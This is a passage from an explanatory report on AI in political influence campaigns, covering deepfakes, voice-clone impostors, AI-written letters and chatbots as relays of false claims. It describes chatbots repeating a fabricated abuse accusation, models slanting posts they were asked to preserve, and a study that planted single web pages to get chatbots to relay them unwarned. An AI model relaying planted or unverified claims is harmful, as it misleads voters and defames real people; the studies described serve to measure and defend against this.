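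The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to figures the security company Alethea gave the New York Times. The Council on Foreign Relations later wrote that more than 850,000 "people" had viewed the video, but the original figure counted views, so the number of people must have been lower. X suspended the account by 22 October. Copies of this video and a similar one about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, were still online five days later, some with hundreds of shares. By election day on 3 November, *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) put the total at more than 1.3 million views.

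The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did the AI Overview that Google places above its search results. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation. Someone who doubted a video and checked it with one of these tools could therefore have become more convinced.

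Nobody has published a count of how many people asked chatbots about the Talarico accusation, and those who asked had probably heard it already. In such cases the chatbot would do more to make the claim believable than to spread it to new people. Chatbots often do better with falsehoods that fact-checkers have had time to answer. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), every chatbot rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Lead Stories found no reports of the Talarico accusation from established outlets when it searched on 21 October, so the chatbots had little reliable material to draw on.

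### What the Talarico videos may have achieved

There is no known measurement of the videos' effect on votes, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its possible scale. Texas has about 9 per cent of the American population. If Texans accounted for the same share of the 850,000 views, the videos had about 77,000 views in the state on the first day. If each of those views came from a different voter, and the accusation reduced Talarico's support among them by five percentage points, he would have lost about 3,800 votes.

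That figure could be too low or too high. Texans were probably more interested in the story than other Americans, and an accusation like this could do more damage than an ordinary political message among people who believed it. But bots and repeat viewers inflate the count. The large account that reportedly shared the accusation has a name that mocks liberals, so few of its followers were probably planning to vote for a Democrat. As with the Russian posts of 2016, many of the people exposed may not have been planning to vote for the side the operation attacked.

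The case also ranks low on Nimmo's scale. The claim moved between communities on X, but established news outlets covered it mainly to debunk it, and only uncritical coverage counts towards category four. Without an endorsement from a prominent person, it belongs in category two or three, which seems too low for a claim that appeared in three widely used AI tools.

AI may not have been essential. In October 2024, Storm-1516 made a nearly identical false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president and another former teacher. Linvill says the operation used a paid actor from West Africa for that attack. One of the Walz videos got millions of views, more than the Talarico videos are known to have had. AI did let the operators imitate a real former pupil. This made the story more believable to anyone who looked up his name, but it also meant that a reporter could call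 him to check it.

Storm-1516 used an even simpler method for its other targets that month, Brown and the Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, Troy Jackson. To make these videos, it dubbed new words over genuine local news broadcasts with synthetic voices. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

### Relayers who are paid, and relayers who don't know

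People far more famous than the accounts that shared the Talarico videos have sometimes spread Storm-1516's fakes. According to YAC News, an activist site, Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr. and Vice-President JD Vance have passed on fakes that researchers attribute to Storm-1516 or to a different Russian network. The site adds that there is no published evidence of contact between the operation and Trump's campaign or Republican organisations. A politician can pass on a fake without any such contact, simply because it fits what they already believe, and this puts the operation in category five without extra effort from its operators.

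Smaller accounts can also help propaganda reach large audiences. DisinfoWatch traced the first widely seen copy of a November 2025 fake that looked like the work of Storm-1516 to a single account on X. Goel and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which a post with almost no audience happens to reach someone who has one.

Russia has also paid for access to an audience. Tenet Media, an American company that began operating in November 2023, published videos by well-known right-wing and libertarian commentators who together had more than seven million followers, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and alleged that RT had secretly funded the company. According to PolitiFact, the prosecutors claimed that RT and the two employees had funnelled nearly $10 million to online commentators.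 They did not charge any of the commentators.

If the allegation is right, RT paid about $1.40 for each follower. The price per person reached was higher, because many people follow more than one of the commentators, and those who follow them elsewhere don't necessarily watch Tenet's videos. But RT wanted the trust that the commentators had spent years building, which a network like CopyCop could not create. Cheaper scripts would have saved RT very little, since most of the money went to the commentators.

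People who relay propaganda don't have to be famous either. In 2020, Russia recruited freelance journalists, including some Americans, to write for left-leaning readers, and didn't tell the journalists whom they were working for. The Iranian operation of 2026 used invented journalists instead, so it had to deceive editors but not writers.

### Parties that publish deepfakes themselves

A political party starts with money, supporters and press coverage, so its content doesn't have to spread from an obscure part of the internet to reach a large audience. Talarico's opponents released a deepfake of him in March 2026, seven months before the Russian videos. The advert, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, showed a computer-made Talarico reciting inflammatory lines to the camera. He never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur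 reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

The fake Talarico spoke for more than a minute. CNN's Daniel Dale said the committee had never before shown a phony candidate talking so realistically for so long, and an expert he quoted called it "hyper-realistic". By reporting on the advert, CNN and Reuters brought it to people who would not otherwise have seen it, but they also told those people it was fake.

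A group called Citizens for Sanity also posted six AI-made adverts mocking Talarico over several days, according to PolitiFact. In Georgia, Republican congressman Mike Collins's campaign published a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff making fun of farmers, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that campaigns and outside groups had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated adverts by 11 October 2026, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). That is much more than any known foreign operation has spent. Campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that YouTube adverts cost $50 per thousand showings. At that price, $137 million would buy about 2.7 billion showings, and the 850,000 views of the Russian videos would have cost about $42,500.

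Spending is an imperfect measure of influence. Viewers usually know that a party's advert is trying to persuade them, whereas the Russian videos posed as a victim's testimony. A fake witness could have a much larger effect on each person who believed it, but it would need to be enormously more persuasive to make up for being shown several thousand times less often. Without AI, much of the $137 million would still have gone on ordinary adverts.

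There is little evidence about the effects of deepfakes released by political parties. During the 2025 government shutdown, Republicans released a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. An NBC News poll later found that 52 per cent of voters blamed Donald Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown, while 42 per cent blamed Democrats. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* argues from this that the video's views on X don't show that it changed minds. That is correct, but the poll doesn't show that the video failed either. The gap might have been wider without the video, and nobody can tell without a comparison group of similar voters who hadn't seen it.

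### Invented presenters with real followings

An operator who can't recruit an influencer can try to create one. Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation, gave one of its X accounts an AI-generated face and used the same face for the narrator of videos about divisive American issues. Such characters have not had much success, and their lips often moved out of sync with their words.

Businesses seem to be better at finding large audiences for AI-made propaganda. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a new kind of company that hires actors to read AI-written scripts about American politics. One presenter, a middle-aged man called "William" who speaks from his kitchen table, has more than 14 million views on YouTube. One of his videos, about celebrities supposedly leaving New York because of its mayor, quickly passed 474,000 views. A video by another presenter, "Omar", got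 more than 250,000.

Other reports do not identify who is behind the content. Semafor's *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* covers supposed news accounts that use AI to portray Democratic-run states as collapsing. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that the European organisation AI Forensics found synthetic images in a quarter of TikTok's top search results and traced over 80 per cent of this content to accounts that use AI agents to produce it. Most of that material is not political, but the accounts could switch to political content at any time.

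The commercial motive may explain why these presenters do better than state propaganda. A company that depends on its videos' popularity has to find topics and titles that real people click on, and drop those that fail. A contractor working for a government may only have to report large audience figures, which bots can supply.

William's view counts are no more reliable than the fake Cher's, and no experiment has tested whether such presenters change their viewers' politics. Many viewers may already agree with them. But if viewers come to trust William as people trust the creators they follow, his owners will be able to reach an existing audience with any script they want. Neither RT nor the group fighting the driving charge could get that from a language model alone. RT had to pay its commentators, and the group has to hope that the radio host likes its chart.

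## Politicians, journalists and analysts as targets and users of AI

A campaign can also directly target the people who make the decision. Suppose eight of the city council's 15 members plan to vote for the driving charge. With the radio host's help, the group's message turned 400 residents against the charge, but none of them can vote on it. If one of the eight councillors changes her mind, the charge fails by eight votes to seven.

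A politician who is persuaded may also persuade some of her supporters to share her view, as the state legislators did with their letters. Journalists and analysts don't vote on policy, but they choose which claims reach readers and investors.

If an AI-written briefing had the same two-point effect on councillors as the group's message had on residents, it would have a one in 50 chance of changing any one councillor's mind. But if all eight supporters of the charge read it and decided independently, the chance that at least one would switch would be about 15 per cent (1 − 0.98⁸). A tiny average effect can therefore matter a great deal when only a few people decide.

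Two points may be too high an estimate for councillors, who hear from officials, party colleagues and lobbyists on both sides and usually know the subject. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed people, and even they were members of the public rather than people who argue about policy for a living.

### AI-written letters to legislators

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could pass for a concerned constituent. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators,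 randomly choosing a human or AI letter for each, and counted the replies.

The reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI letters. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care, and the AI letters' rate was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. On education the AI letters got more replies, but that difference could have been due to chance.

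GPT-3 made mistakes that a current model would be unlikely to make. One letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. AI letters would probably be more convincing now, although legislators in 2020 had less reason to suspect that AI had written to them.

Kreps and Kriner used replies from legislators' offices to judge how credible the emails were, and did not measure legislators' opinions or votes. A reply does not show that a legislator was persuaded, because an office may answer any letter that seems to come from a real constituent, whether or not anyone there agrees with it, and an assistant may write the answer. To measure persuasion, Kreps and Kriner would have had to send letters supporting one side of an issue to a random half of the legislators and compare how the two halves later voted.

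Letters can also influence a politician who finds none of them convincing, because they are evidence of what voters want. A councillor who gets 300 different letters against the driving charge may conclude that her voters are angry. People have tried to exploit this before. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, one campaign generated more than eight million, and one student on the other side generated seven million. Officials could see what had happened because only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but a language model could word every comment differently.

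If politicians learn that AI may have written the letters they receive, they will probably give less weight to all of them, including those from real constituents. Kreps and Kriner suggest that politicians rely more on polls and public meetings. That would protect them from being misled by letters from invented voters, but real constituents who write careful letters would have less influence than before.

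### Impostors who pose as officials

An influence campaign normally needs a trusted person to agree to pass on its message, but an impostor with a clone of that person's voice can use their credibility without their consent.

The FBI warned in May 2025 that people posing as senior American officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many recipients were current or former officials or their contacts. The senders tried to build rapport and then get into the recipients' personal accounts. In December the bureau updated its warning to cover activity since at least 2023, according to Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns*.

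Some of these impostors discussed current events, asked about American policy and offered meetings with high-ranking officials, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). They also asked for personal documents and money. The talk about policy may have served mainly to make those requests believable.

Other cases were about money. In October 2026, Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, members of his family and a bodyguard. They suspect the group of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and presidential staff, according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who joined a Zoom call and helped scammers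 take US$3.8 million from a victim.

A few impostors have had political aims. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns*, an opinion article, recounts how a deepfake of Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, deceived Senator Ben Cardin in 2024. The impostor tried to get him to reveal sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons. People briefed on the FBI's investigation suggested that Russia might be responsible and wanted statements it could use as propaganda. An operation with that aim would not need to change Cardin's views.

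The same article mentions a deepfake of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez criticising a jeans advert, which a prominent news commentator mistook for real and shared with his audience. This is a simple example of the relayed route. The commentator only had to believe the deepfake was genuine to pass it on, and his politics didn't have to change.

No politician in these cases changed position on a policy because of a fake, but it could happen. For example, someone could clone a party leader's voice, call the councillor an hour before the vote and ask her to oppose the charge. She would discover the deception the next time she spoke to the leader, but she would already have voted.

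### GoLaxy's profiles of politicians

GoLaxy, the Chinese company whose leaked documents describe tailored propaganda, has collected information on politicians, journalists and other prominent people. Goldstein and Benson released the material through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents* and interpret it in a Salt Lake Tribune essay, *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises a separate analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab.

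The table separates the company's plans and claims from the evidence that it acted on them.

| Activity | In GoLaxy's documents | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling politicians | 170 files on Taiwanese politicians, and data on American politicians, journalists and academics | The leak includes profiles, though GoLaxy denies collecting data to target US officials |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | Searched 180,000 Twitter accounts for key activists and opinion leaders, then replied to critics from fake accounts | The company's own account, which it now denies |
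| Taiwan, before the 2024 election | Tracked the debate and recommended using bots to divide the parties | A weekly monitoring report from late 2023, but no proof that anyone followed the advice |
| Conversations with AI personas | Personas adapt to each person in real time | No sample conversations |
| United States | A data dashboard for elections | No sign of active deployment as of 2025 |

Reports differ on how many American legislators GoLaxy profiled. Goldstein and Benson's essay counts at least 117 members of Congress, and The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes them as Republicans. The Online Citizen reports that the dashboard covers every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. The recurrence of 117 suggests that someone confused the number of members profiled with the number of the Congress.

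Some of the leaked material seems to be a pitch to senior figures at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so GoLaxy had a reason to exaggerate. This makes its boasts less credible than its admissions, such as that it still had trouble creating large numbers of convincing fake accounts without platforms noticing.

In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that mostly monitors domestic opinion for government offices. She reports that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mainly in testing. Most products help human operators post and comment. She expects AI to be most useful abroad, because these companies have few staff who write well in foreign languages.

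The profiles may be more useful for choosing targets than for tailoring messages to them. Personal details barely made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments. In one project, GoLaxy aimed to sort people named in 50,000 news articles about Taiwan into hardline, friendly, swing and objective figures. If the group fighting the driving charge knew which of the eight councillors was wavering, it could focus all its effort on her. A local lobbyist could probably find that out with a few phone calls, so AI would add little in one city. It would be more useful to a government that wanted to follow thousands of politicians in a dozen countries.

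### AI in newspapers' opinion pages

Politicians also use AI. Stan (2026), in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT*, reports that nearly nine in ten dollars of the AI payments visible in the US House of Representatives' spending records went to ChatGPT. The records can't show whether staff use it to correct spelling or to help decide what positions their boss should take.

Published articles give a better idea of how AI enters public argument. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 44,803 opinion articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The share that Pangram flagged as partly or wholly AI-generated rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was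 4.56 per cent, compared with 0.71 per cent of the same papers' news articles.

Pangram flagged about 156 opinion articles from the summer of 2025 for AI use, and few of these are likely to be false alarms. It flagged only 5 of the 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody had used ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged three or four opinion articles from that summer.

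Guest writers used AI far more than the newspapers' own columnists. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while Pangram flagged less than 0.5 per cent of veteran columnists' articles. The guests included US senators, governors and Nobel laureates, so some AI-written text reaches a mass audience under names readers may trust.

But the software can't measure how much the AI contributed to the argument. It classed 86.5 per cent of the flagged opinion articles as mixed human and AI writing, and only about 0.6 per cent of all opinion articles that summer as entirely AI-generated. A senator may have written an article and asked a chatbot to smooth two paragraphs. Another may have asked a chatbot for the best arguments and put them in her own words, which Pangram would probably class as human writing.

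Russell and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, and it flagged 9.1 per cent. AI is more common in smaller papers, which also use it for a lot of weather reports. The researchers looked closely at 200 flagged articles, each from a different paper, and only seven disclosed that they had used AI.

Pangram flagged a quotation as AI-written in a local story that the reporter seems to have written without AI. The person quoted, or a press officer, had probably used a chatbot, and the reporter may not have known. The group could get its AI-written lines into the city's paper the same way, by sending a quotable statement to a reporter on deadline.

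### Investment analysts on Seeking Alpha

Newspaper data can show how often writers use AI, but not whether this changes how readers respond. Financial markets give a rough measure of readers' response, because investors trade within minutes of reading something they find informative. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes a study of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a site where contributors publish investment analysis for roughly 20 million users. The share of articles with AI-assisted writing rose from 1.6 per cent to a peak of 13.5 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, then fell steeply when the site banned AI in 2023.

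The researchers compared trading in the ten minutes before and after each article appeared. Trading volume rose by 15.6 per cent after human-written articles and by 8.0 per cent after AI-assisted ones. The AI-assisted articles also got fewer comments, and editors picked them less often. Contributors who used AI published 33.1 per cent more articles than those who didn't. If each of their articles had about half the effect of a human-written one, a contributor who started using AI would have had roughly a third less total influence on trading.

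That calculation assumes that AI caused the weaker response. Contributors chose whether to use AI, and those with less to contribute may have been more inclined to use it. AI-assisted articles by people with at least 18 months' experience on the site drew a stronger market response than those by newcomers, which suggests that the writer's knowledge still mattered. The study covers models from 2022 and 2023. Trading volume measures how much investors reacted, not whether they came to agree with the author.

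Contributors also used AI to write about companies that nobody had been covering. The share of firms with coverage on the site rose from about 40 to 47 per cent at the peak of AI use, and the extra articles helped share prices reflect news faster. An average article can have considerable influence if it is the only one on its subject. Similarly, in local politics, a dull AI-assisted analysis of the driving charge may shape the debate if no journalist has written one.

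### How a slight slant could spread

AI can also affect opinion when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. If millions of people use the same tool to improve their posts and it leans slightly to one side, readers get a slightly slanted version of what the writers think. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measured this slant and then modelled its spread.

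Researchers asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts from human-written texts on 13 contested topics, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Other software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Despite the instruction to preserve meaning, the models introduced a slant on most topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies often leaned the same way, so the slants wouldn't necessarily cancel out when people used rival tools.

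In the mathematical model, people repeatedly read each other's posts and adjust their views:

**new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read**

Here *λ* is stubbornness, the weight people give to the view they started with. In the simplest version, the tool pulls every post towards a fixed opinion, *ν*:

**opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν**

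A lower *m* means heavier editing. Suppose residents' average support for the driving charge is 0.4, their stubbornness is 0.3, and everybody uses a tool with an *m* of 0.9 and a *ν* of 0.8. The average edited post then scores 0.44, a slant of 0.04. Readers' average support rises to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. When they write new posts, the tool raises the average score to about 0.465, and their readers' average support rises to about 0.446.

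The process stops when another round changes nothing. Let *B* be the original slant and *s* the total shift in average opinion. Once opinions have settled, posts differ from the starting average by *ms* because their writers have moved, and by *B* because of the tool, so:

*s = (1 − λ)(ms + B)*

Solving for *s* gives:

**total shift = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))**

In the example, the shift is 0.04 × 0.7 / 0.37, or about 0.076, nearly twice the original slant. If residents had a stubbornness of 0.8, the shift would be only 0.01. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential overall, so it does not account for the radio host.

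Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed those assumptions in simulations on real social networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users. The results combine evidence of different kinds:

| Part of the simulation | Source |
|---|---|
| How the tool changes posts | Measured from posts that Google's Gemma 3 model edited |
| Who follows whom | Real network data |
| Starting opinions, stubbornness and the share of people using the tool | Chosen by the researchers |
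| Change in average opinion | Simulated |

On abortion, average opinion moved further towards the tool's side as more people used it. When 60 per cent used it, the shift reached 8.9 times the average slant of a single edit. That is the largest result from many combinations of assumptions, and no one has observed it in a real population. It also assumes that people always accept the edits and that readers move towards whatever they read. Real users might reject a rewrite that overstated their view, or ignore most of the posts in their feed.

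A platform can change the slant of an AI tool by changing its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok adds context. They used X's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half on each side. Grok's statements supported the post's position 35 per cent of the time when the post was pro-choice and more than half the time when it was pro-life. When the researchers removed the instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", they no longer detected a significant slant.

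### When the writer's view is already fixed

Many politicians know what they want to argue before they open a chatbot. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* recounts how Congressman Ted Lieu published an article whose first paragraph came from ChatGPT. Lieu had already decided to argue that AI should be regulated, and he asked the chatbot for an attention-grabbing opening.

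If the councillor has publicly promised to support the driving charge, a drafting tool is similarly unlikely to change her vote, but it could still affect her readers. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, an edited post doesn't change its writer's mind, but followers respond to the edited version, and a councillor has more followers than most residents do. They picked the tool's users at random, so their results don't show how much more a slant would matter if prominent people were the main users.

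The tool could have more influence on the councillor if she hadn't yet decided what she thought of the charge. An aide might ask a chatbot for a speech about it, and she might find that she agreed with the speech. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI writing assistants shifted the opinions people expressed without their noticing. Checking the finished speech with Pangram, an AI-text detector, would not show whether the AI had supplied her opinion or only some of the wording.

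## Chatbots as intermediaries between sources and the public

A general-purpose chatbot, like the one the shopkeeper asked about the driving charge, has features of both the direct and the relayed routes. It talks to her in private, as the group's own chatbot would, but it relays what other people published, as the local paper does.

A chatbot also differs from the radio host, who picks a subject and tells 90,000 people the same thing. The chatbot answers only the people who ask, and may give two of them different answers. Its audience for a claim is the number of people who ask a relevant question multiplied by the share of answers that include the claim. Nearly all of these people will pay attention because they wanted an answer, whereas a campaign's chatbot has to find people willing to talk.

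### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots and 44 per cent use ChatGPT, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), but fewer get news from them. In August, 15 per cent did so at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Sixty-five per cent never did, and only 1 per cent preferred chatbots to other news sources.

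Weekly use of chatbots for news rose internationally from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Press Gazette notes that the same survey found no rise in Britain or the United States. Pew's American result may differ from the Reuters Institute's because Pew also counts people who get news from chatbots only now and then.

People who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in it. The Reuters Institute found that 18 per cent of the heaviest news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of people who followed the news once a day. Use was also higher on the far left and far right. On Zaller's account, such people should be harder to persuade than most.

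Elections are an even smaller use. In October 2026, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 per cent of U.S. adults used chatbots for that purpose. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that about 76 per cent of these users asked about candidates' positions, 71 per cent checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40 per cent sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3 per cent of adults, or some eight million people.

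The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to stop a Republican from becoming mayor. She asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for progressive groups' recommendations and strategic options. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat, Nithya Raman. The advice followed from her stated aim and the sources she had asked for, but Claude still recommended a specific candidate.

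Many more people see AI answers without seeking them out. In August, 77 per cent of American adults saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and the share who saw them often or extremely often had risen from 45 to 59 per cent in a year (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). A resident who types a question about the charge into Google may get an AI-written answer without having chosen one.

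### From a published claim to a trusted answer

Before the group's claim about closed shops can influence the shopkeeper through a chatbot, it has to pass through five steps:

1. **Publication.** The group puts the claim on a web page that software can read.
2. **Training or retrieval.** The model may have learned the claim from its training text, or it may find the page by searching the web when she asks. A claim published this week can usually arrive only by search.
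3. **Selection.** The search returns more pages than the answer will use, so the system has to favour some over others.
4. **Writing.** The model turns the selected pages into an answer. It may state the claim as fact, attribute it to the group, warn that it is unconfirmed or leave it out.
5. **Trust.** The shopkeeper believes the answer, doubts it or checks the sources.

Some American campaigns have started to work on the first step. Run for Something, a progressive group, wondered what ChatGPT said about its roughly 400 endorsed candidates and built a tool that tells campaigns what chatbots say about them, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). NOTUS reports that most operatives still show little interest in the subject, although a few say they have had some success in shaping the answers.

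A publisher can also affect which pages a chatbot selects. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which adding citations to a page that ranked fifth in the search results raised its presence in AI answers by up to 115 per cent. The group could therefore gain by making its page look well sourced, even if the sources don't support the chart.

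The Reuters Institute found that 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. People who distrust chatbots have less reason to use them, so this gap doesn't show that using a chatbot builds trust.

The style of a chatbot's answer also affects how persuasive it is. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after seeing an AI answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved people most. Very confident answers also strengthened or weakened beliefs, but persuaded fewer people to change sides. Chatbots often write in a detailed and measured way, so a false claim that reaches the fourth step may be especially persuasive to the user.

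Users can protect themselves by opening the sources a chatbot links to, provided those sources are better than its answer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. Four per cent of all respondents, or more than four in ten of those users, said they often or always clicked through to the original news. For search engines, the figure was 19 per cent of all respondents. People tend to overstate how often they do this.

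### How a data void lets a false claim through

A data void is a question on which little reliable material exists, so the answer comes from whatever somebody published first. Voids cause harm when the system selects its sources. If the council, the local paper and a university have all written about shops and driving charges, the system can choose their pages over the group's, but if nobody else has, even a cautious system has only the group's page to work from.

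Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. The Council on Foreign Relations recalls that in the last decade they returned Russian propaganda on subjects with little authoritative coverage. But users can see when a page of search results contains only obscure blogs and forums. Guerra and colleagues point out that a chatbot can hide the poor quality of the same sources by turning them into a fluent paragraph.

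They use five kinds of void, which Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd first described for search engines. The examples in the table apply them to the driving charge.

| Kind of void | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search before reliable reports exist | A well-known shop closes, and the group blames the charge within the hour |
| New term | Only the people who coined a phrase have written about it | The group names the problem "toll blight" |
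| Outdated term | Reliable sources drop a phrase that people still search for | The council renames the scheme, and the group keeps writing about the old name |
| Fragmented concept | Different words for one thing lead to different sources | "Clean air charge" finds the council's pages, and "driver tax" finds the group's |
| Loaded question | Reliable sources never address an extreme way of putting the question | "Why does the council want to kill the high street?" |

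Guerra and colleagues tested how easily someone could exploit such gaps. They created 56 of them, published a single web page for each, and put related questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material from the planted page appeared in 31 per cent of answers. The rate was 42 per cent when the page was on an established site or on a new site that the researchers had submitted to search engines, so it was much lower for new sites they had not submitted.

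The chatbots attached a warning to only 27 per cent of the planted material they used or cited. Together, these figures mean that about 22 per cent of all answers passed on the planted content without a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly, if at all, and the researchers found no large difference between the three chatbots.

The experiment started when a user asked a question containing the right words. Guerra and colleagues assume somebody has already prompted the user to look into the subject, for example in a parents' forum or a WhatsApp group. Few residents would type "toll blight" into a chatbot unless they had heard the phrase, perhaps from the radio host. The planted page can then confirm what the host said, but it can't do much to spread the phrase.

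Suppose the city has 200,000 adults, 8 per cent of them ask chatbots about local politics, and a tenth of those ask about toll blight. At the rate in the experiment, about 350 of these 1,600 people would get the group's claim without a warning, and a two-point effect would change about seven minds. The group would need only one cheap web page to do this, so it may be worth its time, but the audience is far smaller than the host's.

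Breaking news creates the widest voids, but few people turn to chatbots first for it. In a 2025 Pew survey, 1 per cent of Americans said they would turn first to chatbots for information about a breaking event, and 28 per cent said search engines, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*. AI summaries in search results could therefore matter more than chatbots in the first hours. The Reuters Institute notes that Google disables its summaries for some breaking-news searches. However, one Google summary still repeated the false accusation against Talarico the morning after the accusation appeared.

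### Why audits of Russian propaganda disagree

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copies and translates material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be trying to influence chatbots. People seem to be only a secondary audience. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing so much material that language models learn it in training or find it when they search.

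NewsGuard, which tested chatbots on the Talarico accusation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5 per cent.

Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question in four separate sessions per chatbot and city, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers supported a false claim, and Gemini produced about two-thirds of those. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site. Most of these treated the claim as unverified or disputed, but four used the link to support a falsehood.

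To find out why the links appeared, the researchers used three kinds of question. The percentages in the table follow from their counts.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

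Pravda links turned up only in answers about claims that reliable outlets had written little about. If millions of articles had successfully groomed the chatbots, the links should also have turned up in answers about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these gaps in coverage, called data voids, explain the links better than deliberate seeding does. They add that the network doesn't seem to aim at voids, since it copies material on all sorts of subjects, including those that Western media cover heavily.

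This is reasonable evidence that flooding the web doesn't work on well-covered subjects, but it can't rule out deliberate seeding of obscure ones. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids by accident, and Guerra and colleagues later showed that a single page can be enough to fill one deliberately. The study also used only 13 different questions, which the researchers repeated, and its design can't separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching.

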